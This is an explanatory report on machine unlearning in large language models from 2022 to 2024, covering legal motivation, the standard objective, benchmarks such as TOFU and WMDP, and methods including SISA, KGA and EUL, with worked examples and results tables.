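# Unlearning in large language models, 2022 to 2024: what models were made to forget, and how

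## What does it mean for a language model to unlearn something?

Machine unlearning is the attempt to remove something a model learned in training without retraining it from scratch. The information to be removed, called the unlearning target, can be as narrow as one person's address or as broad as the knowledge needed to make a pathogen. The idea comes from privacy law and computer security and is older than large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. These models became a main subject of unlearning research between 2022 and 2024.

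### What training does to the weights

A language model is a function with a very large number of adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. It takes in text, split into tokens (words or pieces of words), and returns a probability for every token that might come next. During training, a program runs the model on real text and compares these probabilities with the token that actually follows to compute the loss, usually the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the right token. If the text is "The capital of France is" and the model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.2, the loss is −ln 0.2, or about 1.61. At a probability of 0.9, it would be about 0.11.

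The program then calculates the gradient, which is how much the loss would change if each weight moved a little, and shifts every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. Repeating this process, called gradient descent, over a very large amount of text produces a pretrained model. Fine-tuning is the same process run for a much shorter time on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as the question-and-answer pairs that turn a text predictor into an assistant. Much of what researchers call unlearning is fine-tuning with an unusual loss or unusual data.

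Deleting a document from the training data does not remove its effect on the weights of a model already trained on it. *Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2019) gave four reasons why nobody can find and undo that effect. No method existed for measuring how a single training point affects the weights of a deep network. Training programs draw their data in random order, so the same data yields different weights on each run. Each update to the weights also depends on all the earlier updates. Finally, many different settings of the weights fit the data about equally well, which makes it very hard to link any one document to the setting that training reached.

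A developer cannot fully remove a document's influence by logging the exact change it made to the weights and subtracting that change later. Each update depends on the earlier ones, so every later step would have come out differently without that change, and the subtraction leaves those differences in place. *Short paper* (Grasshoff, Hansen and colleagues, 2026), a survey of erasure rights in machine learning, still lists measuring the influence of a specific data point on a model as an open problem.

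In *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), the European Data Protection Board similarly describes models as usually containing no records that can be isolated, only parameters representing probabilistic relationships. Personal data may still be "absorbed" in those parameters, and someone may be able to extract it.

### Where the idea came from

Cao and Yang named the problem in their 2015 paper, *Towards Making Systems Forget with Machine Unlearning*. Privacy was only one of their motives. An attacker can corrupt a malware detector by slipping false samples into its training data, and the detector must forget those samples before it is safe to use again. In a more everyday example, a colleague lent his laptop to a friend, who searched for the quiz show *Jeopardy!*. The colleague kept getting news about the show on his phone even after he deleted the search.

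The pressure to make models unlearn came from the law. In 2014 the European Union's highest court recognised a "right to be forgotten" in search results, and Cao and Yang report that Google had removed 171,183 links under the ruling by October of that year. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) then put a broader right into statute. Article 17 of *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016) entitles people to have an organisation erase their personal data "without undue delay". A search engine can comply by dropping a link from its index, but a trained model has no such index.

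Cao and Yang's solution was to rewrite learning algorithms so that the model depended on the data only through a few stored sums. Suppose, for example, that a spam filter has counted the word "free" in 400 of 1,000 spam messages. If one of those 400 turns out to have been planted, the operator subtracts it, leaving 399 out of 999, and the filter is the same as if it had never seen that message. For Zozzle, a detector of malicious JavaScript, retraining without a polluted sample took over a day on one real data set, while updating the sums took less than a second.

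Neural networks do not reduce to a few sums in this way. As Bourtoule and colleagues point out, the approach needs an algorithm whose queries to the data are fixed in advance, and no efficient algorithm of that kind exists for deep networks. That leaves retraining, which for a large language model means repeating an extremely expensive training run, possibly for a single request.

Grasshoff and colleagues find wide agreement that full retraining is the most compliant way to erase data from a model, but disagreement about whether companies have to do it. One group of legal scholars holds that Article 17 gives a person grounds to request retraining. The French regulator, CNIL, says a company may in principle refuse because retraining costs so much. Ken Liu's *Machine Unlearning in 2024* (2024) suggests a compromise in which developers collect deletion requests and honour them together when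 they next train a new base model, by a deadline that policymakers set. That would spread the cost over many requests, but each person would have to wait for the next model.

### The retrained model as the standard

The accepted standard for judging unlearning methods that take less compute than retraining is the retrained model, which is trained by the same procedure on the same data, minus the forget set. The forget set is the examples that represent the unlearning target.

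Training involves chance, so retraining can produce many different models, and formal definitions of unlearning compare probability distributions over those models. *Position* (Yoon, Jun and No, 2026) defines an unlearning procedure as exact if, for a training set D and a forget set F within it, the models it produces have the same probability distribution as models trained from scratch on D without F. In practice this means retraining every part of the model that was trained on data in F. A developer can reduce the retraining by planning ahead, as in SISA, which splits the data among separately trained parts so that a deletion affects only one part.

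Approximate unlearning requires the distributions of unlearned and retrained models to be close, rather than the same. The distance between them, by some chosen measure, must be no greater than a tolerance τ. A common version borrows from differential privacy, a mathematical theory of how much any one record may affect a result. It requires that no outcome be more than e^ε times as likely under one procedure as under the other, plus a small allowance δ. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, if 10% of retrained models would give a certain man's birthplace correctly, then between about 9% and 11% of unlearned models must do so.

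The right score on questions about the forgotten material is seldom zero. A model retrained without that material can still guess correctly, or it may have read the same fact in another document that nobody asked to delete. It may also make up an answer. So a model that fails or refuses every question can be less like the retrained model than one that gets a few right.

The standard is also mostly hypothetical for large language models, since nobody will retrain a frontier model to grade an experiment. Ken Liu asks what a model should say about Joe Biden if it had never read that he was a politician, and no one can look up the answer. Most methods called "approximate unlearning" in this field therefore come with no proof that the result is close to a retrained model. Liu calls them "empirical", since the developer trains the model for some further steps and checks whether the outputs look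 right.

### The usual objective

What those further steps try to achieve usually fits one formula. Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, a survey of the field, write it like this:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_f)\in D_f}\big[\ell(y_f \mid x;\theta)\big] \;+\; \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y)\in D_r}\big[\ell(y \mid x;\theta)\big]$$

The procedure adjusts the model's weights, θ, to make the whole expression as small as possible. D_f is the forget set, x is a prompt from it, and y_f is the response the developer wants after unlearning, such as "I don't know". D_r is the retain set, made of prompts x with responses y on which the model should behave as before. ℓ is the loss from ordinary training, which is lower when the model assigns the given response a higher probability. 𝔼 is the average over the set, and λ, which is zero or larger,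 sets how much the retain set counts.

TOFU, a benchmark built on fictional authors, includes a geology writer named Hina Ameen, born in Karachi in 1975. In this example, the forget set is a question asking for her name, with "I don't know" as the chosen response, and the retain set is a question about a different author, with its correct answer. Suppose the original model gives "I don't know" a probability of 0.01 on the first question and the correct answer a probability of 0.9 on the second. The probabilities below are made up for illustration, and λ is 1 in the last column.

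| Model | "I don't know" about Ameen | Correct answer about the neighbour | Forget loss | Retain loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.01 | 0.90 | 4.61 | 0.11 | 4.71 |
| Refuses nearly everything | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 3.00 | 3.05 |
| Refuses selectively | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.22 | 0.16 | 0.39 |

The selective model scores much better when λ is 1, but when λ is 0 only the forget loss counts, so the model that has stopped answering questions about anybody scores best. The retain set is the only part of the formula that protects model utility, meaning how well the model performs on everything it was not meant to forget, and it protects only what its examples represent. If those examples are all about other authors, nothing in the objective stops the model from forgetting where Karachi is.

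The response chosen to replace the old one also matters. A model trained to refuse may also refuse questions it should answer, and a made-up replacement is hard to tell from an ordinary error. Some methods specify no replacement and only train the model away from its old response. The simplest of these, gradient ascent, raises the loss on the forget set. In an example from Liu and colleagues, a model first answered the Ameen question with her name. After one such method was applied, it replied that the author's full name was not mentioned and added the stray word "sierpina".

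The later *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) keeps this frame and adds an optional third term that penalises the new model for straying from the original. Neither version includes the retrained model, so a developer can drive the objective very low and still end up with a model that answers "I don't know" to every question about Ameen, where a retrained model might have confidently invented a name. A low value shows that the optimisation worked, but closeness to the retrained model needs a separate test.

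Three tools recur in the methods that minimise objectives of this kind.

**KL divergence** measures how far one probability distribution P is from another, Q, by adding up P(i) × ln(P(i)/Q(i)) over all outcomes i. Identical distributions score 0. If the original model gives "Paris" 0.9 and "Lyon" 0.1, and the altered model gives each 0.5, the divergence from the first to the second is about 0.37. The order matters, and swapping the two models gives about 0.51. A common use is to keep the altered model close to the original on the retain set, which preserves the whole spread of probabilities as well as the top answer.

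**Adapters** are small trainable modules that a developer inserts into a model whose own weights stay frozen. To make the model forget Ameen, for example, the developer would train only the adapter, and removing it would restore the original model.

**LoRA** (low-rank adaptation) is a related method that learns a change to an existing weight matrix as the product of two thin matrices. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, a rank-8 change requires 65,536 trainable numbers instead of nearly 16.8 million.

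### Two aims under one word

The forget set in the formula can be used either to remove the influence of particular data on the model or to remove a capability, wherever the model learned it. Liu and colleagues separate these aims, linking the first to intellectual property and the second to safety. They also note that the forget set need not come from the model's training data. That makes sense only for the second aim, since text the model never saw has no influence to remove.

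*Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) mentions in passing the example of a scientific paper on designing new viruses. Suppose a developer deletes the paper and retrains the model from scratch. This is perfect data removal, by definition, but the new model may explain the technique almost as well as the old one did, because the textbooks and the rest of the literature are still in the training set. Suppose a second developer leaves the training data alone and fine-tunes the model until it fails every question about virus design. If that failure survives determined attempts to get around it, the capability is gone. As a way to delete the one paper, though, the fine-tuning has removed too much, because a model retrained without the paper would still answer many of those questions.

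*Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025) reports that models completed passages word for word after the researchers had filtered those passages out of the training data. Given the start of a list of American presidents with their terms of office, a model supplied the next entries. Many of the published samples are lists, runs of dates or repeated phrases, which a model can continue from general knowledge or from the pattern alone, so they are little help in judging whether a model could produce a private address missing from its training data. But they show that an output matching a document is poor evidence that the document was in the training set.

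Data removal can also require a developer to remove abilities it wants to keep. Yoon and colleagues imagine a company that trained its model, without permission, on worked mathematical solutions written by a competitor's system. Blocking the model from reproducing those solutions is easy, but if they made it better at mathematics in general, a model retrained without them would lack that improvement, and a faithful unlearning method would have to remove it too.

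They conclude that the field should keep the word "unlearning" for data removal and call the rest suppression, editing or alignment, though they would accept a qualified term such as "behavior unlearning" if it came with a clear guarantee. The case for precision is good, but it is hard to sort the methods into these categories. Yoon and colleagues class gradient ascent as suppression of outputs, while the survey *SoK* (2025) treats it as the typical method intended for removal. Both describe the same update, and only a comparison with a model retrained without the data could show how much of the data's influence it had removed.

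## What were models asked to forget, and by which methods?

A 2024 survey by Liu and colleagues tabulates 22 works on unlearning in language models, published from 2022 to 2024, listing each one's target, method, efficiency (where measured) and two kinds of test. Tests inside the unlearning scope use prompts on which the model's behaviour should change, such as questions about Harry Potter, while tests outside it use prompts on which behaviour should stay the same, such as questions about geography.

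The targets vary greatly in scope. *Privacy Adhering Machine Un-learning in NLP* (Bannihatti Kumar, Gangadharaiah and Roth, 2022) made classifiers forget individual sentences from film reviews. *Unlearning Bias in Language Models by Partitioning Gradients* (Yu, Jeoung and colleagues, 2023) targeted the tendency to link professions with one gender. By 2024 the targets included hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity.

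The table below regroups the 22 works by target, listing those with several targets more than once. The two entries for Wang and colleagues in 2024 are separate works by different people.

| Target | Works and methods | Tests of forgetting |
|---|---|---|
| Training examples of classifiers and translators | Bannihatti Kumar and colleagues, 2022: SISA with adapters, retraining only the affected parts. Wang and colleagues, 2023: fine-tuning with KL divergence. Chen and Yang, 2023: KL divergence, training only an added adapter. Pawelczyk and colleagues, 2023: examples with wrong labels in the prompt | Predictions on the forgotten examples |
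| Private or memorised text | Jang and colleagues, 2022: gradient ascent. Wu and colleagues, 2023: editing the neurons that respond to the text. Barbulescu and Triantafillou, 2024: gradient ascent guided by how well the model memorised each passage. Wang and colleagues, 2024: removing factual relations from particular layers | Prompts that draw out the text |
| Toxicity and bias | Lu and colleagues, 2022: fine-tuning with a reward. Ilharco and colleagues, 2022, and Zhang and colleagues, 2023: subtracting the weight change that training on toxic text produces. Yu and colleagues, 2023: updating only the weights most tied to bias. Yao and colleagues, 2023: gradient ascent with random answers and KL divergence. Wang and colleagues, 2024: as above | Toxic or stereotyped prompts |
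| Harry Potter and other copyrighted text | Eldan and Russinovich, 2023: relabelling with generic text. Yao and colleagues, 2023, and Wang and colleagues, 2024: as above. Thaker and colleagues, 2024: a second model as a filter. C. Y. Liu and colleagues, 2024: detecting relevant prompts and scrambling their numerical form | Questions and passages to continue |
| Facts | Ishibashi and Shimodaira, 2023: relabelling with refusals. Patil and colleagues, 2024: model editing | Original and adversarial questions |
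| Fictitious authors (TOFU) | Maini and colleagues, 2024: fine-tuning with several losses. Zhang and colleagues, 2024: negative preference optimisation (NPO), a slower relative of gradient ascent. Wang and colleagues, 2024: imitating a reference model, with reverse KL divergence. Thaker and colleagues and C. Y. Liu and colleagues, 2024: as above | Questions about the authors |
| Hazardous knowledge (WMDP) | Li and colleagues, 2024: RMU, which pushes internal activations towards a random direction. C. Y. Liu and colleagues, 2024: as above | Multiple-choice questions |

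The survey by Liu and colleagues classes the method of Yu and colleagues as relabelling. This report instead describes it as closer to gradient ascent on a selected part of the model, because the main version of the method uses no new labels and lowers the probability of the pronoun that fits the stereotype.

### From deleted examples to exam questions

Four of the 22 works aimed to make a model respond as a retrained one would. All four date from 2022 or 2023 and worked at least partly on text classifiers, which are practical to retrain for comparison. Bannihatti Kumar and colleagues retrained one of their classifiers in about half an hour. Liu and colleagues mark these four entries with an asterisk because retraining a large language model for the same comparison is impractical.

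The field moved roughly from deleting examples to removing knowledge and capabilities, though two of the four works from 2022 already dealt with toxic output. The bigger change was in what counted as evidence of forgetting. Eldan and Russinovich wanted a model that produced no Harry Potter content, whether it had learned it from the novels, blog posts or the news. Retraining a model without that content for comparison would require finding every such text in the training data, so it is much easier to test the unlearned model with questions such as who Harry's friends are.

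Question-and-answer tests have since become close to universal. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) compares 18 benchmarks, 17 of which use questions with short or multiple-choice answers. The exception is the Harry Potter benchmark, which uses only text completion. The most widely used benchmarks are TOFU, used by 31 of the works in the survey, and WMDP, used by 17, while eight of the 18 have no listed users. The survey excludes classification tasks as outside its focus, although a good part of the early work was about them.

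Questions have an advantage over text completion, which can be vague. Qiu and colleagues point out that a model could reasonably continue "Tom likes to eat" with "apples" or "at midnight". Multiple choice is even easier to mark and rules out invented answers, but a model that has none of the relevant information will still get about a quarter of four-option questions right by chance.

Asking a model questions cannot show whether the influence of a particular document is gone, since the model may have learned the answer from another source. TOFU avoids this problem by using invented authors. Researchers fine-tune one model on all the invented biographies, and can then use little compute to fine-tune another without the ones to be forgotten. The second model stands in for a retrained one, so researchers can use both the older test, comparison with a retrained model, and the newer one, asking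 questions.

### The missing tests

Liu and colleagues mark two works as lacking one of the two kinds of test. Bannihatti Kumar and colleagues measured accuracy, retraining time and memory, but never checked whether the classifier had forgotten anything. This omission is less serious than it seems, because their method deletes the example and resumes training from a copy of the model saved before the example was used. The new model is never trained on the example, so a test of forgetting could only catch a record-keeping error. For nearly every other method in the table, omitting that test would be a serious fault.

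Yu and colleagues measured model utility by how often a model gives a meaningful sentence a higher probability than a nonsensical one, such as "Girls tend to be more fish than boys". After unlearning, this score fell from 0.873 to 0.837 for one version of BERT, an early language model, and from 0.917 to 0.839 for RoBERTa, a similar one. The statement in the other entry that they did not evaluate utility is therefore not quite correct. However, the sentences came from the same benchmark they used to measure bias, and they did not test the models on any downstream task.

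Efficiency is the most common omission in the survey. Eleven of its 21 rows (one row covers two works) have no entry for it, even though the main reason to use an approximate method is to avoid the computation that retraining requires.

### What should the model answer instead?

Developers who make a model forget something have to decide how it should respond when a user asks about it. For example, the TOFU benchmark includes a question about a geology author born in Karachi in 1975. A developer might want the model to give the answer a retrained model would give, to refuse, or to give a different name. The developer might also accept any answer other than Hina Ameen. This choice largely determines the method, because it determines what the forget term of the loss has to reward.

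A refusal is the simplest response to train. The developer pairs each question in the forget set with the answer "I don't know" and fine-tunes the model on these pairs. A filter outside the model can also produce refusals, without any training.

Substitution also works by relabelling, but it requires believable replacements. Eldan and Russinovich swapped Harry Potter terms for generic ones, so that "Quidditch" became "Skyball". According to *SoK*, one advantage of substitution over refusal is that a wrong answer makes the model look as if it never knew the information, whereas a refusal reveals where something was deleted. The drawback is that the developer has deliberately trained the model to give false answers.

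Matching a retrained model is harder because the developer doesn't have its answers. SISA gets them by retraining the affected parts, while other methods need a substitute for those answers. *Unlearning in LLMs* (Lizzo and Heck, 2026) describes a 2023 method by Wang and colleagues that trains the model so that its predictions on the forget set relate to a reference model's as they would on unrelated data. Work on this aim often uses KL divergence because the developer also wants to copy the retrained model's uncertainty.

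If the developer doesn't specify a replacement response, gradient ascent or NPO can be used with only the forget set. But neither method specifies what the model should say instead, which is why the reply about Hina Ameen ended in "sierpina".

A middle course is to train the model towards its own next-best guess. *SoK* describes a loss that does this, the inverted hinge loss, which equals 1 plus the probability of the token to be forgotten, minus the probability of the most likely other token. Suppose the token to be forgotten is the birth year "1975", and the model gives it a probability of 0.9 and "1974" a probability of 0.05. The loss is 1 + 0.9 − 0.05 = 1.85. If the two probabilities are swapped, it falls to 0.15. The next-best guess is more likely to be a sensible word than what the model produces after gradient ascent.

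Each choice also damages the rest of the model differently. *A Closer Look at Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2024) attributes this to the similarity between the questions to forget and the questions to keep. For example, questions about one TOFU author look much like questions about another. Lowering the probability of the right answer to a question the model should forget tends to lower it for similar questions the model should still answer. Raising the probability of "I don't know" on the first kind of question tends to raise it on the second, so the model refuses questions it should answer. The paper argues that the usual retain losses do not prevent these refusals, and that refusal training needs a retain loss designed for it.

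Researchers still disagree about how a model should respond when asked about content it was made to forget. Qiu and colleagues found that some works require only that the content stay out of the model's answers, some require an explicit "I don't know", and others require the retrained model's answer, even if it is a specific mistake. The same refusal can therefore pass in one work and fail in another, so their scores are not comparable even when both used the same benchmark.

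### Later classifications

Liu and colleagues call everything from gradient ascent to wrongly labelled prompts "influence erasure". Their only broad division is between methods that change the model and methods that change its input. *SoK* instead classifies methods by whether they are intended to remove knowledge or suppress it. It counts gradient ascent, NPO and the subtraction of toxic weight changes as attempts at removal. It counts refusal training, wrong labels, RMU, adapters and prompts as suppression, which is meant only to keep knowledge out of the answers, even if it remains in the model. A data protection law may require removal, while suppression may be enough to keep a chatbot from giving out dangerous instructions.

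*SoK* concludes, from attacks that recover forgotten answers, that methods based on gradient ascent also mostly suppress knowledge, even though they are intended to remove it. It classifies adapters as suppression because the original weights stay frozen. This is convincing while the adapter is a separate part that someone can switch off. But a developer can also add a LoRA change into the original weights and release only the sum, which leaves no separate adapter to switch off. In that case, only a test can show whether the knowledge is gone.

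Qiu and colleagues sort unlearning methods by stage, according to whether they apply during training, after training, or when the model is answering. This tells a developer which methods are still available. A developer whose model is already trained can't use SISA, and one who can only send prompts to another company's model is limited to the last stage. They also separate how the weights change from which weights change, two things the 2024 table combines. "Gradient ascent" describes how they change, while "neuron editing" mostly describes which ones change. RMU involves both, because its loss acts on the activations of one layer and training updates only that layer and the two before it. A developer could combine almost any loss with almost any selection of weights, and a comparison of two methods may not show which of the two choices made the difference.

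Lizzo and Heck's newer scheme, which divides methods by whether they centre on data, parameters or architecture, is not an improvement. Two of the methods could easily swap categories. Gradient ascent is listed under data, although it changes the weights directly, and the Harry Potter method is listed under parameters, although its main idea is to replace the training labels.

All these schemes focus mainly on the model, while Xu and colleagues start from the whole system around it. They ask in turn what the request covers, which components are in scope, where the information sits, what the method changes, and what claim the tests support. An assistant may hold an old address in a stored record, in a summary of the user's profile and in a saved reply, so deleting the record leaves two copies. Besides the two kinds of test in the 2024 table, their list of evidence includes persistence (whether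 the information stays removed after later updates) and completeness (whether the tests covered every place it could be).

In one experiment, researchers planted made-up secrets in 50 chat histories and then deleted the raw records from the assistant's memory. With one model, the leakage score in the worst-affected store was still 0.20, because summaries of the chats had survived. Rewriting the summaries reduced the score to 0.11, and purging everything reduced it to zero.

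In another prototype, researchers removed medical questions from both a model's weights and its memory. Searches of the memory then returned none of the deleted items, but the model still answered 73% of the removed questions correctly. General medical knowledge surely accounts for some of those answers, since the model scored 92.5% on other test questions, but how much is unknown because there was no retrained model for comparison.

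## How can a text classifier or translator forget training examples?

Text de-classification means making a classifier forget chosen training examples, such as one customer's reviews. Developers can retrain only the part of the model that saw the examples, or adjust a finished model until its predictions resemble those of a model retrained without them. Some of these methods work on translators too. In-context unlearning changes the prompt instead of the model's weights.

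### SISA: retraining one part

Bourtoule and colleagues designed SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated training) for developers who can plan ahead. Suppose a company has 100,000 labelled film reviews and wants a classifier that separates the favourable from the unfavourable.

1. **Sharding.** The company shuffles the reviews and splits them into 10 shards of 10,000, with each review in one shard only.
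2. **Isolation.** It trains a separate model on each shard. The ten models never exchange weights or gradients, so a review can influence only one of them.
3. **Slicing.** It divides each shard into 5 slices of 2,000. Training starts on slice 1, and the program saves a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint. Training then continues on slices 1 and 2 together, the program saves another checkpoint, and so on until the model has trained on all five slices.
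4. **Aggregation.** To classify a new review, the company runs all ten models and takes the majority label.

Now a customer asks the company to delete a review in slice 3 of one shard. The company deletes the review and that shard's last three checkpoints, which the review influenced. It then loads the checkpoint saved after slice 2 and resumes training. If each stage goes through its data once, the work is as follows.

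| Stage | Reviews in original training | Reviews in retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Slice 1 | 2,000 | 0 |
| Slices 1–2 | 4,000 | 0 |
| Slices 1–3 | 6,000 | 5,999 |
| Slices 1–4 | 8,000 | 7,999 |
| Slices 1–5 | 10,000 | 9,999 |
| Total | 30,000 | 23,997 |

The original training processed 30,000 reviews, the same as three passes through the shard's 10,000 reviews without slicing. Training a single model with three passes through all 99,999 remaining reviews would mean processing 299,997, or 12.5 times as many as SISA needs here. Most of the saving comes from the shards. Slicing saves a fifth of the work in this example and about 27% on average over the five possible slices. It can't make the average deletion more than 1.5 times faster, however many slices the company uses.

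In exchange, the company has to store 50 checkpoints, including the ten models in use. It also has to keep all the remaining reviews, since it may need to train on them again.

The saving shrinks quickly when requests arrive together. For K random requests handled in one batch, with N examples and S shards, the expected number of examples in the affected shards, ignoring slices, is

$$N\left(1-\left(1-\tfrac{1}{S}\right)^{K}\right)-K$$

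With the company's 10 shards, one request affects 9,999 reviews, 10 requests affect about 65,000, and 30 affect about 96,000, nearly all of them. In the experiments, too, the advantage disappeared at about three requests per shard. Bourtoule and colleagues think this is tolerable because real deletion requests number roughly one per million examples.

More shards also make each model weaker, since it learns from fewer examples. On a two-class set of shopping records, 20 shards of 50 slices each made eight deletions 4.63 times faster than full retraining and lowered accuracy by less than 2 percentage points. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes of image, 39 deletions were only 1.36 times faster, and top-five accuracy, the share of images for which the right label is among the model's five best guesses, fell by 19.45 points. On another image task with 10 shards, starting from a pretrained model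 kept the drop in top-five accuracy below one point. That is encouraging for text, where most classifiers start from a pretrained model.

### Smaller checkpoints for language models

SISA's checkpoints need a lot of storage when the classifier is a pretrained language model. BERT-base has about 110 million weights, or roughly 440 megabytes, so the company's 50 checkpoints would fill 22 gigabytes. With a model of 7 billion weights at two bytes each, they would fill 700 gigabytes, and the company would have to run ten such models to classify one review.

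Bannihatti Kumar and colleagues avoided this by freezing BERT and saving only the parts they trained. In SISA-FC, those parts are a few fully connected layers on top of BERT that turn its output into a label. In SISA-A, they are adapters inside BERT's own blocks, equal to about 1–5% of its parameters. The 50 checkpoints would need between 0.2 and 1.1 gigabytes, plus one shared copy of BERT.

They tested both versions on three tasks from GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests. In SST-2, the model judges whether a sentence from a film review is positive. In QQP, it judges whether two questions on the website Quora are duplicates, and in MNLI, whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. They took 60,000 examples from each task, held back a fifth for testing and used five shards. The table compares SISA-A with a single adapter model retrained in full.

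| Task | Accuracy, full retraining | Accuracy, SISA-A | Time, full retraining | Time, SISA-A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 0.93 | 0.92 | 1,580 s | 147 s |
| QQP | 0.82 | 0.80 | 1,750 s | 145 s |
| MNLI | 0.75 | 0.70 | 1,868 s | 145 s |

SISA-A was therefore 11 to 13 times faster. The paper's abstract gives a hundredfold speed-up, but this seems to come from a misplaced decimal point, since the gain on SST-2 is listed as 9,748% and the reported times work out to 975%. Even an elevenfold speed-up is more than the SISA formulas predict. With five shards, a single random deletion should be at most 7.5 times faster on average. The deleted examples may have fallen in late slices, or the training schedule may have been lighter than the original.

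SISA-FC retrained even faster and needed less storage, but its accuracy was 20 to 30 points lower than SISA-A's, which is too large a drop for most uses. SISA-A did worse than ordinary BERT with little training data, perhaps because each model trained on its first small slice so many times that it overfitted.

Retraining time also depends on the order of the data. When Bannihatti Kumar and colleagues simulated deletion requests that fell mostly in the last slices, retraining time stayed flat as the number of requests grew. A company could therefore put data from the customers most likely to ask for deletion in the last slices. Bourtoule and colleagues warn that such grouping may make predictions less fair, since the people a model treats badly may be the ones who want their data erased. Lizzo and Heck cite later work in which SISA-style training made large language models less fair.

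SISA-FC and SISA-A remove the influence of fine-tuning data exactly, but they don't remove the influence of pretraining data. If a customer's review was also in the text used to pretrain BERT, the frozen weights still carry its influence. Qiu and colleagues found that later methods of this kind also mainly cover the further training of a pretrained model, because pretraining is too large and complex.

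### KGA: matching a gap

*KGA* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) aims to make a trained model treat the forget set as it treats text it has never seen, without retraining it from scratch. Some unseen sentences are easy and others hard, so it is difficult to know what that treatment would look like. *KGA* solves this problem by comparing pairs of models.

The method needs a small set of new data that is similar to the training data but was never part of it. The developer trains one helper model on this new data and a second on the forget set, both with the same architecture as the original model. The original's outputs should differ more from the first helper's on the new data than from the second helper's on the forget set, because the original was trained on the forget set but not on the new data. The developer then updates a copy of the original until its outputs differ from the second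 helper's on the forget set as much as the original's differ from the first helper's on the new data.

With KL divergence as the measure of disagreement, the objective is

$$\mathcal{L}=\sum_{(y,z)}\Big|\,\mathrm{KL}\big[A^{*}(y)\,\|\,A_f(y)\big]-\mathrm{KL}\big[A_D(z)\,\|\,A_n(z)\big]\Big|+\alpha\sum_{x\in D_r}\mathrm{KL}\big[A^{*}(x)\,\|\,A_D(x)\big]$$

A_D is the original model, and A* is the copy being unlearned. A_f is the helper trained on the forget set, and A_n is the helper trained on the new data. The program draws random pairs of an example y from the forget set and an example z from the new data. The last term keeps the copy close to the original on retained examples x, and its weight α is 0.1 in the experiments.

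Training stops once the difference between the two divergences has shrunk to a chosen fraction σ of its starting value. Suppose the divergence is 0.50 on the new data and starts at 0.10 on the forget set, a difference of 0.40. With σ = 0.1, training stops when the difference is 0.04 or less, so the divergence on the forget set must rise to at least 0.46.

Wang and colleagues tried this on LEDGAR, a set of contract clauses that a model sorts into 13 types, and on IWSLT, a set of German sentences with English translations. In the table, F1 measures classification accuracy, and BLEU measures how much a translation overlaps with a human one. Both run from 0 to 100.

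| Model | LEDGAR, test F1 | LEDGAR, forget set F1 | IWSLT, test BLEU | IWSLT, forget set BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 96.1 | 98.2 | 29.0 | 47.2 |
| Retrained | 96.2 | 95.5 | 28.6 | 31.5 |
| SISA, 5 shards | 95.5 | 94.6 | 21.3 | 21.6 |
| KGA | 96.0 | 96.4 | 28.4 | 29.4 |

Classification is a weak test of forgetting here, because the original and retrained models are less than three points apart on the forget set. Translation is a better test, because the original model did far better on sentences it had trained on. KGA removed almost all of that advantage without making other translations noticeably worse. SISA lost more than seven points of BLEU on the test set, since each of its models trained on only a fifth of the sentences. KGA was also faster than both SISA and full retraining when deleting 100 contract clauses.

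A rival method that pushed the model towards a randomly initialised one reduced BLEU on the forget set to zero. That score is much further from the retrained model's than the original model's score was before unlearning.

In another test, the researchers deleted every training pair with the word "sister" in the English translation. The retrained model then translated "Schwester" as "Nurse", another meaning of the German word, while KGA's model incorrectly gave "Girl".

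KGA needs extra data and two extra models, one of which is trained on the examples to be deleted. A company using KGA to honour a deletion request would have to destroy that model afterwards.

### EUL: an added unlearning layer

Chen and Yang (2023), in *Unlearn What You Want to Forget*, leave the original model frozen and train small adapters, which they call unlearning layers, inside it. Their method is known as EUL, for efficient unlearning. In the experiments, the developer trains only 0.5% of the parameters, with a loss made of three parts:

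$$\mathcal{L}_{KL}=\alpha\sum_{x\in D_r}\mathrm{KL}\big[F(x)\,\|\,F'(x)\big]-\sum_{x\in D_f}\mathrm{KL}\big[F(x)\,\|\,F'(x)\big]$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{TASK}=\sum_{(x,y)\in D_r}\ell\big(F'(x),y\big),\qquad \mathcal{L}_{LM}=-\sum_{x\in D_f}\ell_{mask}\big(F'(x)\big)$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{EUL}=\mathcal{L}_{KL}+\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{TASK}+\gamma\,\mathcal{L}_{LM}$$

The teacher, F, is the original model, and the student, F′, is the same model with the unlearning layers added. The KL part rewards the student for matching the teacher on retained data and for diverging from it on the forget set. The task part keeps the student accurate on the retained examples. The last part reverses the pretraining exercise of filling in hidden words, so that the student gets worse at restoring words hidden in the forgotten text. The weights α, λ and γ were 0.8, 1.0 and 0.2, and training alternated between a round on retained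 data and a round on forgotten data.

Unlike KGA's objective, this one has no target for how different the student should become on the forget set, so more disagreement always lowers the loss. The effect is easy to see on IMDB, a set of film reviews, where the researchers removed 0.5% of the training data from T5-base, a language model from around 2020.

| Model | Test accuracy | Retain set accuracy | Forget set accuracy | Time |
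|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 93.2 | 100 | 100 | – |
| Retrained | 92.8 | 100 | 92.5 | 6,685 s |
| SISA | 92.4 | 98.2 | 91.5 | 1,580 s |
| EUL | 93.0 | 100 | 65.7 | 1,200 s |

Chen and Yang count a lower score on the forget set as better, so they rank EUL first. But its score is 27 points below the retrained model's. The retrained model classified the deleted reviews about as well as the test reviews, while EUL's model was unusually bad at classifying the deleted ones. Anyone with a list of reviews could use such errors to guess which ones someone had asked to delete. The KL part causes most of this gap, since accuracy on the forget set was 90.8 when the researchers left it out.

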